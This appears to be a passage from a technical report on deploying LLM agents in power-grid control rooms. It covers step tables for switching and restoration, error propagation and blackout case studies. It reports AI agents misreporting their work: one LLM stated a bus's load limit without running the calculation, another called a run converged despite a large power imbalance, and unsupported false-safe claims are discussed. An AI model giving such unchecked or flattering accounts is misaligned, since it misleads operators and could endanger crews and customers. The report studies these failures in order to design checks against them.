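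Rojas and colleagues compared their own agent with X-GridAgent on a 39-bus test network. Both agents calculated losses of about 43.6 megawatts, which is a small check on the figure. Rojas and colleagues describe X-GridAgent's verification as implicit, whereas their own agent has a separate check.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) divides the work among agents by subject. One agent finds the cheapest generator settings that respect the limits, another analyses contingencies, and a planner and a coordinator direct requests between them. The first agent solved the 118-bus case every time with each of six LLMs. The contingency agent was asked to name the five most critical lines in the same network. Five of the LLMs chose the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137 percent. GPT-5 Mini chose four of those lines and one other, and reported 165 percent.

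Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the other five models missed. Either those five missed the worst case or GPT-5 Mini was wrong. They had no reference answer for this task, but the network has only 186 lines and transformers, so an ordinary script could remove each in turn and show which answer is right. The ranking at step 6 is an LLM judgement that engineers could largely replace with a written rule.

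One of their sample runs also shows why step 4 requires a power balance. The solver reported convergence with no violations, but demand was 4,242 megawatts and generation only 3,868.4, a gap of 373.6 megawatts. The agent's report mentioned the gap and recommended a check, but still called the convergence good. The cause may have been a reporting fault, but a study should stop there until somebody knows. Kim says in Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, an article about the project, that the system verifies all its numerical results before users see them, but the sample run does not meet that standard.

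### Relieving an overload

This sequence starts after one line has tripped and the loading on another has risen above its limit. The times assume that operators have 30 minutes to correct the overload, but some equipment ratings allow less.

| Step | Input and its age | Tool call | Effect, and how to undo it | Time allowed | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the overload | Flow under 1 minute old; current rating | EMS export | Reads | 1 minute | A second measurement is available |
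| 2. List available remedies | Status of plants, switches, batteries and customers, under 5 minutes old | Resource databases | Reads | 1 minute | The overload is real |
| 3. Choose candidates* | Results of steps 1 and 2 | Text editor | Changes a draft; edit it | 1 minute | Each remedy has an owner who can act |
| 4. Test each candidate | A fresh copy of the present grid | Power flow and N-1 analysis | Changes a study copy; discard it | 5 minutes | The copy reproduces the overload |
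| 5. Recommend one* | Results of step 4 | Operator display | Changes the display; withdraw it | 1 minute | At least one candidate passed |
| 6. Ask the operator | Grid state, read again | Approval screen | Records a decision; cancel it before step 7 | 3 minutes | The grid still matches the tested case |
| 7a. Redispatch | Approved plant outputs | Dispatch instruction | Changes live generation; reverse it as fast as the plants can move | 10 minutes | Another plant can make up the difference |
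| 7b. Topology change | Approved switching steps | Breaker command | Changes the live grid; reverse the switching if conditions allow | 2 minutes | No crew depends on the breaker, and protection suits the new layout |
| 7c. Storage | Battery charge under 1 minute old | Battery setting | Changes live output; stop it, but the energy is gone | 1 minute | The charge will last until a longer remedy works |
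| 7d. Demand response | Customers available now | Reduction request | Changes live demand; release the customers, but their lost work stays lost | 10 minutes | Contracts allow the request |
| 8. Confirm the relief | Readings from after the command | EMS export | Reads | 2 minutes | The equipment has had time to respond |

The steps take 24 minutes with redispatch or demand response, which leaves six minutes in reserve. If every candidate fails at step 4, operators barely have time for a second round, so they should prepare a conventional remedy in parallel.

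The closest published prototype is *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025). One agent reads the network and its violations, a planner chooses actions, an executor applies them to a simulated copy, a validator reruns the analysis and a summarizer explains the outcome. If a plan makes matters worse, the software restores the copy. The planner is instructed to try switching first, then batteries, then cutting customers' demand. It cannot redispatch generators.

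Zhang and colleagues tested six LLMs on simulated networks of 14, 30 and 69 buses, with up to 29 violations at once. Four of the models resolved every case, while the two smallest resolved 63 and 44 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged under six seconds, and the larger models took more than 16. Some of the actions could not be taken in a control room. For instance, the agent's planner can place a battery at a bus that has none, which is a decision for network planners.

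A case also counted as resolved once no overloads, voltage violations or disconnected buses remained, which does not show that the grid was N-1 secure. Zhang and colleagues compared the six LLMs only with one another and left a comparison with a conventional optimiser to future work, although the test networks had at most nine controllable elements. If these were all switches, a script would need to test at most 512 combinations. The experiment therefore shows that LLMs can find a working remedy on a small network, but gives no reason to prefer them to a solver.

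LLM judgement may be more useful when engineers struggle to write the goal as a formula. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) reports that using an LLM as the optimiser is practical for such tasks. The evidence is preliminary, from a single 200-bus case, and the platform is for planning research.

### Preparing a switching order for maintenance

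Suppose engineers have approved Thursday's outage and a crew will work on the line between two substations. Staff usually start by opening the circuit breaker at each end. They then open the disconnectors, which isolate the line but cannot safely interrupt its load current. They lock and tag the disconnectors, test that the line is dead, and close earthing switches, which connect it to the ground. The crew receives permission to start only after these steps. To return the line to service, staff make sure that every crew has finished and left, then remove the earths before reconnecting anything.

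| Step | Input and its age | Tool call | Effect, and how to undo it | Time allowed | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the outage and scope of work | Current revision | Outage database | Reads | Seconds | An engineer has approved the outage |
| 2. Read the diagram and switch positions | Current diagram; positions minutes old | Diagram store, EMS export | Reads | Seconds | The request identifies the exact work site |
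| 3. Find every possible source of voltage | Results of step 2; register of customers' generators | Network trace | Reads | 5 minutes | The diagram and the EMS agree |
| 4. Write the order* | Results of steps 1 to 3; switching rules in force | Text editor | Changes a draft; edit it | 5 minutes | Every source has an isolation point |
| 5. Write the return to service* | The draft from step 4 | Text editor | Changes a draft; edit it | 5 minutes | The draft lists every lock, tag and earth |
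| 6. Simulate each operation | Both drafts; Thursday's expected grid | Switching simulator, power flow | Changes a study copy; discard it | 10 minutes | The copy starts from Thursday's expected positions |
| 7. Check and sign | Drafts and simulation results | Document system | Changes an official document; cancel and reissue it | At least a day before the work | A second qualified person has checked every line |
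| 8. Check again on the day | Switch positions seconds old | EMS export | Reads | Just before the first operation | The signed order is the latest version |

The simulator at step 6 should reject any operation that opens a disconnector under load or closes an earthing switch onto a live line. Both rules are fixed, so code can check every draft against them. The simulator cannot detect a source missing from the records, such as a generator a customer installed without telling the utility, so the crew must still test the line on site.

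None of the six prototypes compared in this section writes switching orders. Yang and colleagues list "operation tickets", the Chinese term for switching orders, among the tasks that might suit a small trained model, but they trained their own model only to edit grid models. Many utilities have standard templates for common jobs, and filling in a template leaves the LLM much less room for error than writing the order from scratch.

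### Isolating a fault and restoring supply

A tree has fallen on a feeder, and its breaker has tripped. The aim is to isolate the damaged section and restore power to everyone else, in part from a neighbouring feeder.

| Step | Input and its age | Tool call | Effect, and how to undo it | Time allowed | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the trip, fault indicators and meters | Under 1 minute old | EMS, outage management system | Reads | Seconds | Automatic attempts to reclose have finished |
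| 2. Locate the damaged section | Readings from step 1; present switch positions | Fault-location program | Reads | 1 minute | The indicators are working |
| 3. Look for people and hazards* | Emergency calls, crew notes and work permits, up to the minute | Call and crew records | Reads | 2 minutes | The search covers the whole feeder |
| 4. Open the switches around the damage | Result of step 2 | Switch commands | Changes the live grid; reclose after repair | 1 minute | The section is dead, and automatic reclosing is off |
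| 5. Confirm that they are open | Positions from after the command | EMS export | Reads | Seconds | Every switch has replied |
| 6. Test the restoration plan | Demand before the fault; present weather | Power flow | Changes a study copy; discard it | 1 minute | The case allows for higher demand after an outage |
| 7. Restore the customers before the damage | Results of steps 3 and 5 | Breaker command | Changes the live grid; reopen it, but an injury is permanent | 1 minute | No person or hazard is near the line |
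| 8. Restore the customers beyond it | Result of step 6; neighbouring feeder's loading under 1 minute old | Switch command | Changes the live grid; reopen it, but an injury is permanent | 1 minute | The neighbouring feeder has room, and no one is near the line |
| 9. Confirm supply | New meter readings | Outage management system | Reads | 5 minutes | The meters have had time to restart |

Demand is often higher after an outage than before it, because heaters and refrigerators start at the same time. A plan based on pre-outage demand can overload the neighbouring feeder and black out its customers as well.

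Most of this sequence suits conventional automation. The LLM is useful at step 3, where a caller may describe sparks near a school in words that no fixed rule anticipated. The line may not be clear even if the agent finds no such report, so the agent's output should be able to stop a restoration but never to authorise one.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a fault that cut off 5 buses on one network and another that cut off 13 on a second. Their planner could operate switches, use batteries and reduce demand. The simulation had no crews, fallen wires or emergency calls, so it tested whether an LLM can do the easier part of restoration, reconnecting buses in a model.

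Alarm triage is a simpler sequence because the agent only reads data and gives advice. It reads new alarms with their timestamps, groups those from the same equipment or event, compares them with the latest state estimate, finds the relevant procedure and suggests which alarms to handle first. Grouping by equipment and time can follow fixed rules, while the suggested order often depends on the LLM's judgement. The agent should not acknowledge or silence alarms, because this would change what other operators see, even though it does not operate grid equipment.

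### Where LLM judgement replaces a fixed procedure

The prototypes differ widely in how much they leave to the LLM.

| Prototype | What the LLM decides | What ordinary software decides |
|---|---|---|
| GridMind | Plan, choice of tools, ranking of critical lines | Power flow, generator settings, format of results |
| Grid-Agent | Which switches, batteries and customers to use | Power flow and remaining violations |
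| X-GridAgent | Plan, choice of tools, whether a task is complete, summaries between tasks | Grid calculations |
| PowerDAG | Next tool and its inputs | Whether required tools have run |
| *Grid-Mind* | Reading of the request, choice of tools, explanation | Order of study stages, pass or fail, largest safe connection |
| RTE's server | Plan and tool calls, after the user approves the plan | Simulation and filtering of results |

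*Grid-Mind*, which is unrelated to GridMind, gives the LLM the least freedom in its main study. The LLM explains the verdict on a new connection but cannot change it. Each connection goes through up to four stages in a fixed order. The first is a power flow in which voltages must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times their nominal value. The second is an N-1 analysis with wider limits, which by default fails a project only if it causes new failures. The other two, a simulated fault and a check of local grid strength, can apply to solar plants and other equipment that connects through power electronics.

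The design became stricter after an LLM skipped the calculation. When asked how much demand one bus could take, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 megawatts without calling a tool. The verified limit was 3.9 megawatts. Ordinary code now recognises such questions and starts the search for the limit itself. It tests the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the limit and repeats. Searching from 0 to 500 megawatts to within one megawatt takes about nine studies.

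The LLM still has to choose the tool for other requests, and it chose correctly for 84 percent of 50 simulated requests on the 118-bus network. It handled only five of eight complete requests to connect new demand correctly, mostly because the agent asked for details it did not need. Unnecessary questions waste time but are much safer than guesses.

A utility can use the asterisks in the same way. Engineers should code any step whose rule they can state, such as ranking overloads or checking a switching order, and leave the LLM to explain the result. For steps that depend on free text, they should decide in advance what the agent does when it finds no clear answer. Picault and Goubet would also show the user the whole plan before anything runs, and ask for approval again whenever the study starts a new round of actions. The second request is important because approval of the original plan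 does not cover steps the agent adds later.

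## Tracing what an error in the middle of a sequence does

Two identical lines, A and B, feed a town that draws 180 megawatts (MW). Each line can carry 200 MW. A third identical line, C, is open, and B has to come out of service for maintenance. The job takes two switching operations, closing C and opening B, and their order matters.

Identical lines share a load equally. If the agent closes C first, each line carries 60 MW, and if one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each. When B then opens, A and C carry 90 MW each, and either can carry the full 180 MW if the other fails. The supply is N-1 secure throughout. If the agent opens B first, A carries all 180 MW. No overload alarm sounds, because A is within its rating, but the town would lose power if A failed before C closed. Once C is closed, the grid is in the same state as after the right order.

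A stale load reading can lead the agent to a wrong conclusion even when its actions are in the right order. If the reading is 180 MW but the town now draws 230 MW, the agent will close C, open B and report that the grid is secure, because it calculates that either line could carry the load alone. Losing either line would actually put 230 MW on the other, 15 percent above its rating. The agent's report is a false-safe conclusion, meaning a claim, unsupported by a valid calculation, that an unsafe grid state is secure.

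| Lines in service | Load of 180 MW: flow on each line | After one line fails | Load of 230 MW: flow on each line | After one line fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (start) | 90 | 180 | 115 | 230, overloaded |
| A, B and C (C closed first) | 60 | 90 | 76.7 | 115 |
| A alone (B opened first) | 180 | Town loses supply | 230, overloaded | Town loses supply |
| A and C (end) | 90 | 180 | 115 | 230, overloaded |

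At 230 MW, the grid was insecure before the job began. Closing C made it secure, and opening B made it insecure again. An engineer with the right reading would have closed C and kept B in service until the load fell.

Two lines are enough for any load up to 200 MW, so an error of 15 MW in the reading would have changed nothing, while an error of 25 MW would have reversed the answer. A study should therefore report how far the load could rise before its conclusion fails. That margin also limits how old the reading can be. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires transmission operators in the EU to run contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. If the town's load is rising by 2 MW a minute, it uses up the 20 MW margin in ten minutes, so a result that is recent enough for the regulation may already be wrong.

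### Seven kinds of error

All the errors below could occur in this one job, and none of them has to trigger an error message.

| Error | Example | Why it can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Stale or wrong input | The agent uses 180 MW when the load is 230 | The power flow converges and shows no overload |
| Wrong tool argument or unit | The agent removes A from the model instead of B | The lines are identical, so the flows come out the same |
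| Omitted step | The agent never tests the loss of a line after B opens | Both remaining lines are well within their ratings |
| Wrong order | The agent opens B before it closes C | The final state is correct |
| Misread result | The agent takes "no overloads" to mean N-1 secure | The result itself is correct |
| Unsupported claim | The agent writes that C is fit for service, but no tool has checked | The sentence looks like one based on a record |
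| Failure to stop | C does not close, and the agent opens B anyway | Opening B is part of the approved plan |

The wrong argument is harmless in the study. But if the agent later copies "line A" from the model into the switching order, staff will isolate A while the crew goes to work on B, which could kill someone.

The tool calls that Rojas and colleagues print from one repair by their contingency agent show how small such errors can be. The agent saves a snapshot of the network, switches off the line with index 2, runs a power flow and searches for voltages outside 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value. It finds 1.070 at bus 5 and 1.090 at bus 7, lowers the generators' voltage settings and then finds no violations. If the agent had entered an upper limit of 1.10, the same search would have found nothing to repair, and if it had entered index 3, it would have studied a different line. Because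 the search covers only voltages, its final count of zero violations does not rule out an overloaded line.

Unit errors are easier to catch when they make a value too large than when they make it too small. An agent that enters 180,000 for the town's load, because the source gave kilowatts instead of megawatts, will get absurd flows or no solution. If the source gave gigawatts and the agent enters 0.18, the lines look almost empty and every contingency passes. Software that checks inputs therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Yang and colleagues' agent for distribution networks raises an exception that alerts its LLMs when, for example, generation exceeds a built-in limit. Such checks catch impossible values, but they miss plausible wrong ones, such as a load of 180 MW on a day when the true figure is 230 MW.

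An unsupported claim needs a different test because it may happen to be true. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for grid studies, tests whether an agent's claims are supported by a tool result and pass a separate engineering check.

Engineers should classify an error by the first step that went wrong. In the stale-load case, the power flow, the contingency test and the report were all correct for the load value they were given, so rewriting the report template would not fix the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed agent runs, on question-answering and programming tasks rather than grid work, to the earliest fault that led to each failure. In 44 of the runs, a check had approved something wrong. These runs had begun with five kinds of fault, including wrong decisions, invented facts, misread observations and garbled handoffs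 between agents. A stricter reviewer might help with some of them, but a reviewer given the wrong task will approve the wrong solution however careful it is.

### An action taken and advice followed

An error can reach the grid directly, when an agent with permission to operate equipment sends a wrong command, or indirectly, when a person follows an agent's wrong advice. Advice is usually safer because a person can reject it. However, wrong advice can leave the grid exposed for much longer than a wrong command, which is often visible within seconds.

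A rough comparison for the town's supply assumes that each line fails once a year on average, that two minutes pass between the two switching operations, and that the maintenance takes eight hours. If the agent opens B first, the chance that A fails before C closes is about 1 in 260,000. The real chance is probably higher, since switching itself disturbs the grid. If a dispatcher instead releases B because of the false-safe conclusion, and the load stays at 230 MW, the chance that A or C fails during the work is about 1 in 550.

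The consequences also differ. Losing A in the first case blacks out the town at once. In the second case the surviving line is 15 percent overloaded, and operators may have some minutes to cut demand by 30 MW, but they will have no plan ready because the study found no need for one.

Wrong advice also spreads into other people's schedules and studies. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that a minor error in one agent's output likewise passes to other agents as they share results. Someone then has to find every decision that relied on the original report, as well as correct the report itself.

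### When a good end state hides a bad path

An evaluator who looks only at the final grid would give both switching orders the same mark. On larger networks, switching sequences often break operating limits even when the starting and final layouts are within them. Han, Hill and Song (2022), in *Optimal Topology Transition*, simulated a 39-bus network that changes its layout every four hours to reduce generating costs. Every starting and target layout was within limits, but across 60 changes, about half of the unplanned switching sequences broke a limit on the way. When the lines were switched one at a time, in an order chosen by an optimiser, a quarter of the sequences still broke a limit.

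For more than a fifth of the changes, no sequence of the necessary operations stayed within limits, so the optimiser had to add temporary operations, such as closing a line and opening it again later. The analysis used a DC power flow and limits that did not include N-1 security, so a stricter test would probably reject more sequences.

Sometimes the generators must change along with the layout. Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Reconfiguration*, give an example on a 5-bus network where the target is cheaper to run and within all limits. Changing the generators' output first loads one branch to 112 percent of its rating. Switching first loads a different branch to 105 percent. An agent that only rearranges these two steps will never find a safe path. The solution is to move the generators partway, to an output that is acceptable under both layouts, then switch, and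 then move them the rest of the way. In symbols, the intermediate output P¹ must satisfy

P¹ ∈ F(τ₀) ∩ F(τ*)

where F(τ₀) is the set of generator outputs that respect the limits under the old layout and F(τ*) is the same set for the new one. If the two sets do not overlap, the grid has to pass through a third layout. Morsy and colleagues add that some targets may be impossible to reach from the present state at all. An agent needs a way to report this, or it may settle for the least bad sequence and present it as a solution.

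A switching sequence can also damage equipment without leaving a trace in the final power flow. When a line opens or closes, the electrical load on nearby generators changes abruptly and can shock their shafts. In *Power Grid Topology Control*, Han, Xu and Hill (2026) limit this change at every switching operation in their planning model. They are less concerned about the breakers, which can often withstand tens of thousands of operations.

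An agent can also make an error by sending two correct commands in the correct order but only a second apart. Operators of transmission networks normally leave enough time between operations for the grid to settle. According to the same monograph, the disturbance from an operation can last from milliseconds to tens of seconds where much of the power comes through electronic converters, as it does from solar plants and batteries.

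### Safe and conditionally safe trajectories

Control engineers formally distinguish between keeping a grid within its limits throughout a sequence and only ending within them. *Safe Trajectory Sets for Online Operation of Power Systems under Uncertainty* (Klein-Helmkamp, Möllemann et al., 2024) defines a feasible region F, the set of states that meet all the grid's limits. A trajectory is the series of states y₀, y₁, …, y_T that a controller takes the grid through. A set of trajectories is safe if every state of every trajectory lies in F. It is conditionally safe if every final state y_T lies in F and any violations on the way stay within temporarily acceptable bounds. If any trajectory ends outside F, the set is unsafe.

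The definitions apply to all the trajectories a controller might produce. This suits LLM agents because their steps vary from run to run, so one run without errors does not show that an agent is safe.

Whether a sequence counts as safe depends on what F contains. Klein-Helmkamp and colleagues distinguish safety, which means staying within limits, from security, the ability to withstand a disturbance. If F contains only line-loading limits, opening B first is safe, because A never carries more than 200 MW. If F also requires N-1 security, the same sequence is only conditionally safe at 180 MW. With a true load of 230 MW, both orders are unsafe under this stricter test, because both end in an insecure state. A utility that asks a vendor for a "safe" agent should therefore specify F, which for transmission work should normally include N-1 security.

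There is a good case for accepting conditional safety. Klein-Helmkamp and colleagues point out that a moderate overload does not immediately damage a line or trip its protection. Han, Hill and Song argue that slight violations can be acceptable when switching is rare and quick. European rules exempt transmission operators from the N-1 criterion "during switching sequences", according to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*. An agent that had to keep every intermediate state free of violations might refuse useful work or add switching operations with their own risks.

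These arguments justify a temporary violation that someone has planned. The planner knows how large it will be, how long it may last and what to do if the next step fails. An agent that opens B first by mistake has no such plan. If C then fails to close, the town depends on a single line until someone reconnects B or repairs C. If the agent tries to close C first and it fails, A and B stay in service and the town is no worse off. A sequence that can safely stop after any step is therefore better, and a utility should require one wherever it exists.

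The tolerance also applies only to limits that can be exceeded briefly. A line takes minutes to overheat, but closing an earthing switch onto a live line causes a short circuit immediately, so conditional safety is useless for such steps.

Operators may be less able to tolerate brief violations in future, even of thermal limits. Han, Xu and Hill expect grids with more wind and solar power to switch more often, under more varied flows and closer to their limits. A brief violation that was reasonable to allow once a month may not be if it happens several times a day.

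Small errors in the data can also push a well-designed controller over a limit. Klein-Helmkamp and colleagues simulated a conventional feedback controller on a 110-kilovolt network with 119 buses. With perfect data, all its trajectories were safe. In a further 63,000 simulations, with errors of up to 2 percent in the measurements and 5 percent in the controller's model of the network, about 40 percent of the trajectories included at least one state outside F. Most of these states were near the limits of the transformers that connect the network to the transmission grid. The paper still concludes that the controller is safe and robust, which seems inconsistent with its own definition of robustness. The controller was not an LLM agent, but an agent that works from the same measurements would face the same problem close to a limit.

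### Switching that operators cannot simply reverse

On a transmission grid, an operator may not be able to undo a wrong switching operation by reversing it, because opening a line changes the voltage angles at its two ends. Many plans nevertheless rely on being able to do so.

The power that flows over a path is roughly

P = P_max sin δ

where δ is the difference in voltage angle between the two ends and P_max is the most the path could carry in theory. Take two regions joined by a strong line with a P_max of 2,000 MW and a weak detour with a P_max of 500 MW. One region sends the other 250 MW. With both paths in service, 2,500 sin δ = 250, so the angle is about 6 degrees. The strong line carries 200 MW and the detour 50.

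An agent now opens the strong line by mistake. All 250 MW must take the detour, so 500 sin δ = 250 and the angle δ widens to 30 degrees. Even if the detour is within its rating and the operator notices the mistake at once, the operator may be unable to reclose the line. Before a breaker closes, a synchronism-check relay usually compares the voltages on the breaker's two sides and blocks the command if the angle between them is too wide. Closing anyway would send a surge of power through the line and jolt nearby generators.

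If the relay allows 20 degrees, the operator must first reduce the transfer to 500 sin 20°, or about 171 MW, by lowering generation in one region by about 79 MW and raising it in the other. According to Han, Xu and Hill, conventional generators can change their output by 2 to 30 percent of capacity per minute. A 400 MW plant at the slow end of that range would need about ten minutes. During that time only the detour connects the two regions, and losing it would separate them.

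An agent's plan should therefore include a tested way to reverse each switching operation. Before the agent opens a line, a power-flow calculation should give the angle across the open breaker, to be compared with the relay's setting. If the angle will be too wide, the plan should list the generators whose output would have to change before the line could close again. Several of the prototypes restore a saved copy of the network model after a bad plan, but this does not change the real grid.

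### How errors add up over a sequence

If a sequence has n steps and each has an independent chance e of going wrong, the chance that all of them are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each of 20 steps is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8 percent. At 99.9 percent a step, it is 98.0 percent. An agent that handled 500 requests a night in 20-step sequences would make at least one error in about 91 of them at 99 percent a step, and in about 10 at 99.9 percent. Many of these errors would be harmless, so the share of right final answers may be higher than the share of error-free sequences.

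Now add a check after each step that catches a fraction c of the errors, and assume that the agent then corrects them. The chance of a sequence without an uncaught error becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

A check that catches 90 percent of errors cuts the rate of uncaught errors from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a step, which raises the share of 20-step sequences completed without an uncaught error from 81.8 to 98.0 percent. For a utility, adding the check is as good as finding an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes, and probably easier. But if the check also stops 1 percent of correct steps, it will interrupt about 18 percent of error-free sequences.

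A single check at the end does almost as well on the share of sequences without an uncaught error, which is 98.2 percent if the check catches 90 percent of the faulty ones. But if the agent opens B before closing C, only a check between the steps can prevent the danger. By the end the danger has passed, and a check of the final grid finds nothing wrong.

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent of each other and that the agent's errors are independent of the check's. The first assumption can understate the share of error-free sequences. If each step is wrong 1 percent of the time but the errors all fall in the same few sequences, up to 99 percent of sequences can be error-free. If no two errors fall in the same sequence, 80 percent are error-free. The 81.8 percent figure is therefore close to the worst case for that error rate.

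The second assumption matters more because it usually makes the check look better than it is. A second power-flow program that reads the same stale load of 180 MW will confirm the first program's answer. If one error in five comes from an input that the agent and the check share, and the check misses all of those but catches 90 percent of the rest, it catches only 72 percent of errors overall. Adding another check that uses the same inputs hardly helps, because it misses the same shared errors.

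| Arrangement, 20 steps | Sequences without an uncaught error |
|---|---|
| 99% per step, no check | 81.8% |
| 99.9% per step, no check | 98.0% |
| 99% per step, with a check that catches 90% of all errors | 98.0% |
| The same check, but blind to one error in five | 94.5% |
| Two such checks with the same blind spot | 95.9% |
| Two fully independent checks | 99.8% |

Failed agent runs outside the grid suggest that shared errors are common. Wang and colleagues found that agents kept and reused a wrong piece of information in 74 of 95 runs. In the 88 runs where they could measure it, the first fault typically came about a fifth of the way through, so most steps came after it and could build on it. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on the contradiction in only 7. Some checkers worked out the same wrong answer from the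 same inputs.

An LLM classified these runs, and no human reviewers checked its classifications. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it would leave out most runs in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered. The figures therefore describe how uncaught errors propagate, but are little help in estimating how often agents catch errors.

The runs also suggest that catching an error does not ensure its correction. Someone or something flagged a problem in 29 of them, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically the agent made a new plan that still relied on it. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to correct the error in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

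A check is most useful when it relies on evidence that the agent did not use. For the town, the meters on A and B are enough to catch the stale reading of 180 MW without a power-flow calculation. Before the work starts, they show 115 MW each, which adds up to 230 MW.

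## What past blackouts show about wrong and missing steps

Blackout investigators have recordings from the hours before the collapse and can rerun events in simulation, so their reports are good evidence on whether intermediate errors matter. People made all the decisions in the four blackouts below, and no LLM agent took part.

In each case it helps to separate the triggering step, which starts the chain of failures, from the underlying weakness, which already exists and lets the failures spread. Preventing the trigger avoids a blackout that day, but another trigger may cause one the next week if the weakness remains. The same trigger does little harm to a grid without the weakness.

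### A skipped step in a switching order

On 8 September 2011, a technician for the utility Arizona Public Service (APS) had to isolate a capacitor bank at one end of a 500-kilovolt line that carried power from Arizona towards San Diego. The control-room operator read him steps 6 to 16 of the switching order, and he repeated each one and marked it on his copy. He carried out step 6 but wrote the time on the line for step 8, because he was busy arranging help for a later task. When he returned to the order several minutes later, he continued with step 9, skipping steps 7 and 8 (FERC and NERC, 2012).

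Step 8 would have closed a switch that let the current bypass the capacitor bank. Because he had skipped that step, the disconnector he opened at step 9 was still carrying current and began to arc. At 15:27:39 the arcs from two phases touched, and protection tripped the line within 43 milliseconds.

The line had been carrying 1,391 MW, well below its limit of about 1,800 MW. The power shifted to other routes, including two Imperial Irrigation District (IID) transformers. Their loading jumped to 130 percent of normal, and relays set to trip at 127 percent disconnected both within 40 seconds. IID had a plan for this loss, but it relied on turbines that take about ten minutes to start, and the next transformer tripped after four minutes. The disturbance lasted 11 minutes. About 2.7 million customers, with a combined demand of roughly 7,800 MW, lost power.

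The skipped step triggered the cascade, but the grid was already not N-1 secure before the technician touched the switch. The same line had tripped as recently as July without a cascade. FERC and NERC calculated that 600 MW more generation near the Californian end of the line, and 600 MW less in Arizona, would have kept the two transformers at about 111 percent, safely below their trip setting.

Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, IID's contingency analysis showed that losing one of the two transformers would push the other past its trip point. The operator did not have the display open, and its alarms made no sound. Reducing the load on the transformers then would also have lessened the effect of losing the line.

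After the trip, APS told the reliability coordinator that the line would be back in service within minutes. But the voltage angle across the open line exceeded the relay's 60-degree limit, and too little generation was available to reduce it. The coordinator accepted the claim and took no action to protect the main remaining route into San Diego. APS needed two hours to restore the line.

A check before step 9 that the bypass switch was closed would have caught the skipped step. The operator and technician had checked the order carefully before the work began, but this confirmed only that the technician understood the steps, not that he had done them. An audible contingency alarm might have been enough to catch the weakness. IID now requires its operators to keep the contingency results on display at all times.

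### A calculation that nobody repeated

In September 2006 a German shipyard asked E.ON Netz, a transmission operator, to switch off a double 380-kilovolt line over the river Ems at 01:00 on 5 November so that a cruise ship could reach the sea. According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, E.ON Netz and its neighbours RWE and TenneT each studied the outage in advance and found their grids heavily loaded but secure. E.ON Netz and TenneT also agreed to cut the trading capacity between them by 350 MW from midnight to 06:00.

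At noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to move the outage three hours earlier, to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON Netz studied its own network again and provisionally agreed, but did not tell its neighbours until 19:00 on 4 November. The forecast it had sent them the previous evening left out the outage. The cut in trading capacity still began at midnight, after the new switching time, and market rules no longer allowed a change. The neighbours' original studies were sound, but they covered conditions that would not exist at 22:00.

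At 21:29 E.ON Netz ran a power flow, which showed no violations. Its staff then assumed "without numerical computation" that the grid would still be N-1 secure once the line was off. RWE ran an N-1 analysis, but only to check whether its own grid would be secure. E.ON Netz switched off the line's two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. *Grid-Mind* reports an error similar to E.ON Netz's, in which an LLM stated how much demand a bus could take but had not run a study.

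The grid was now insecure. The flow on one line between E.ON Netz and RWE was close to the level at which protection at RWE's end would trip the line. The protection settings differed at the two ends, and E.ON Netz had paid no specific attention to the difference. When the flow rose further, E.ON Netz staff tried to relieve the line by connecting two busbars, the conductors that join lines inside a substation. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes, but again did not calculate the effect. Simulations after the event showed that the current rose by 67 amperes instead. The line tripped within seconds, shortly after 22:10.

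Other lines followed, and the continental grid split into three parts. The western part was short of generation, and more than 15 million households lost supply. Operators reconnected the three parts 38 minutes after the split.

Unlike in Arizona, one company, E.ON Netz, created both the weakness (an insecure grid) and the trigger (connecting the busbars), about half an hour apart. An N-1 calculation before 21:38 should have exposed the weakness, but only if it used RWE's protection setting; the grid might have passed with the setting from E.ON Netz's own end of the line. A power flow calculation before the busbars were connected would probably have shown that the current would rise. UCTE recommended running N-1 analysis regularly, linking it to the alarm system, and simulating corrective actions numerically.

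### A control room without a true picture

The blackout of 14 August 2003 was much larger. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario. Some areas had no power for four days.

At about 12:15 the state estimator at MISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the Midwest, produced a result that did not fit the measurements. An analyst turned off its automatic runs, corrected the fault and forgot to turn them back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator still could not find a solution because its model showed an Ohio line in service that had tripped at 14:02. The estimator was fully working again at 16:04.

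At 14:14, the alarm program at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped. The utility's operators did not know this, and a screen without new alarms looks much as it does when the grid is running normally. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines failed after touching trees. Several people telephoned to report trouble, but the operators did not realise how serious it was. The load shifted to smaller lines, which also began to fail. The loss of another 345-kilovolt line at 16:05:57 started a cascade that broke up the northeastern grid within about six minutes.

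A tree touching a line triggered this blackout, not an operator's wrong step. Missing steps were part of the underlying weakness because they left staff unable to see that the grid had become insecure. The main groups of causes named by the Task Force were inadequate understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, poor tree trimming and weak support from reliability coordinators.

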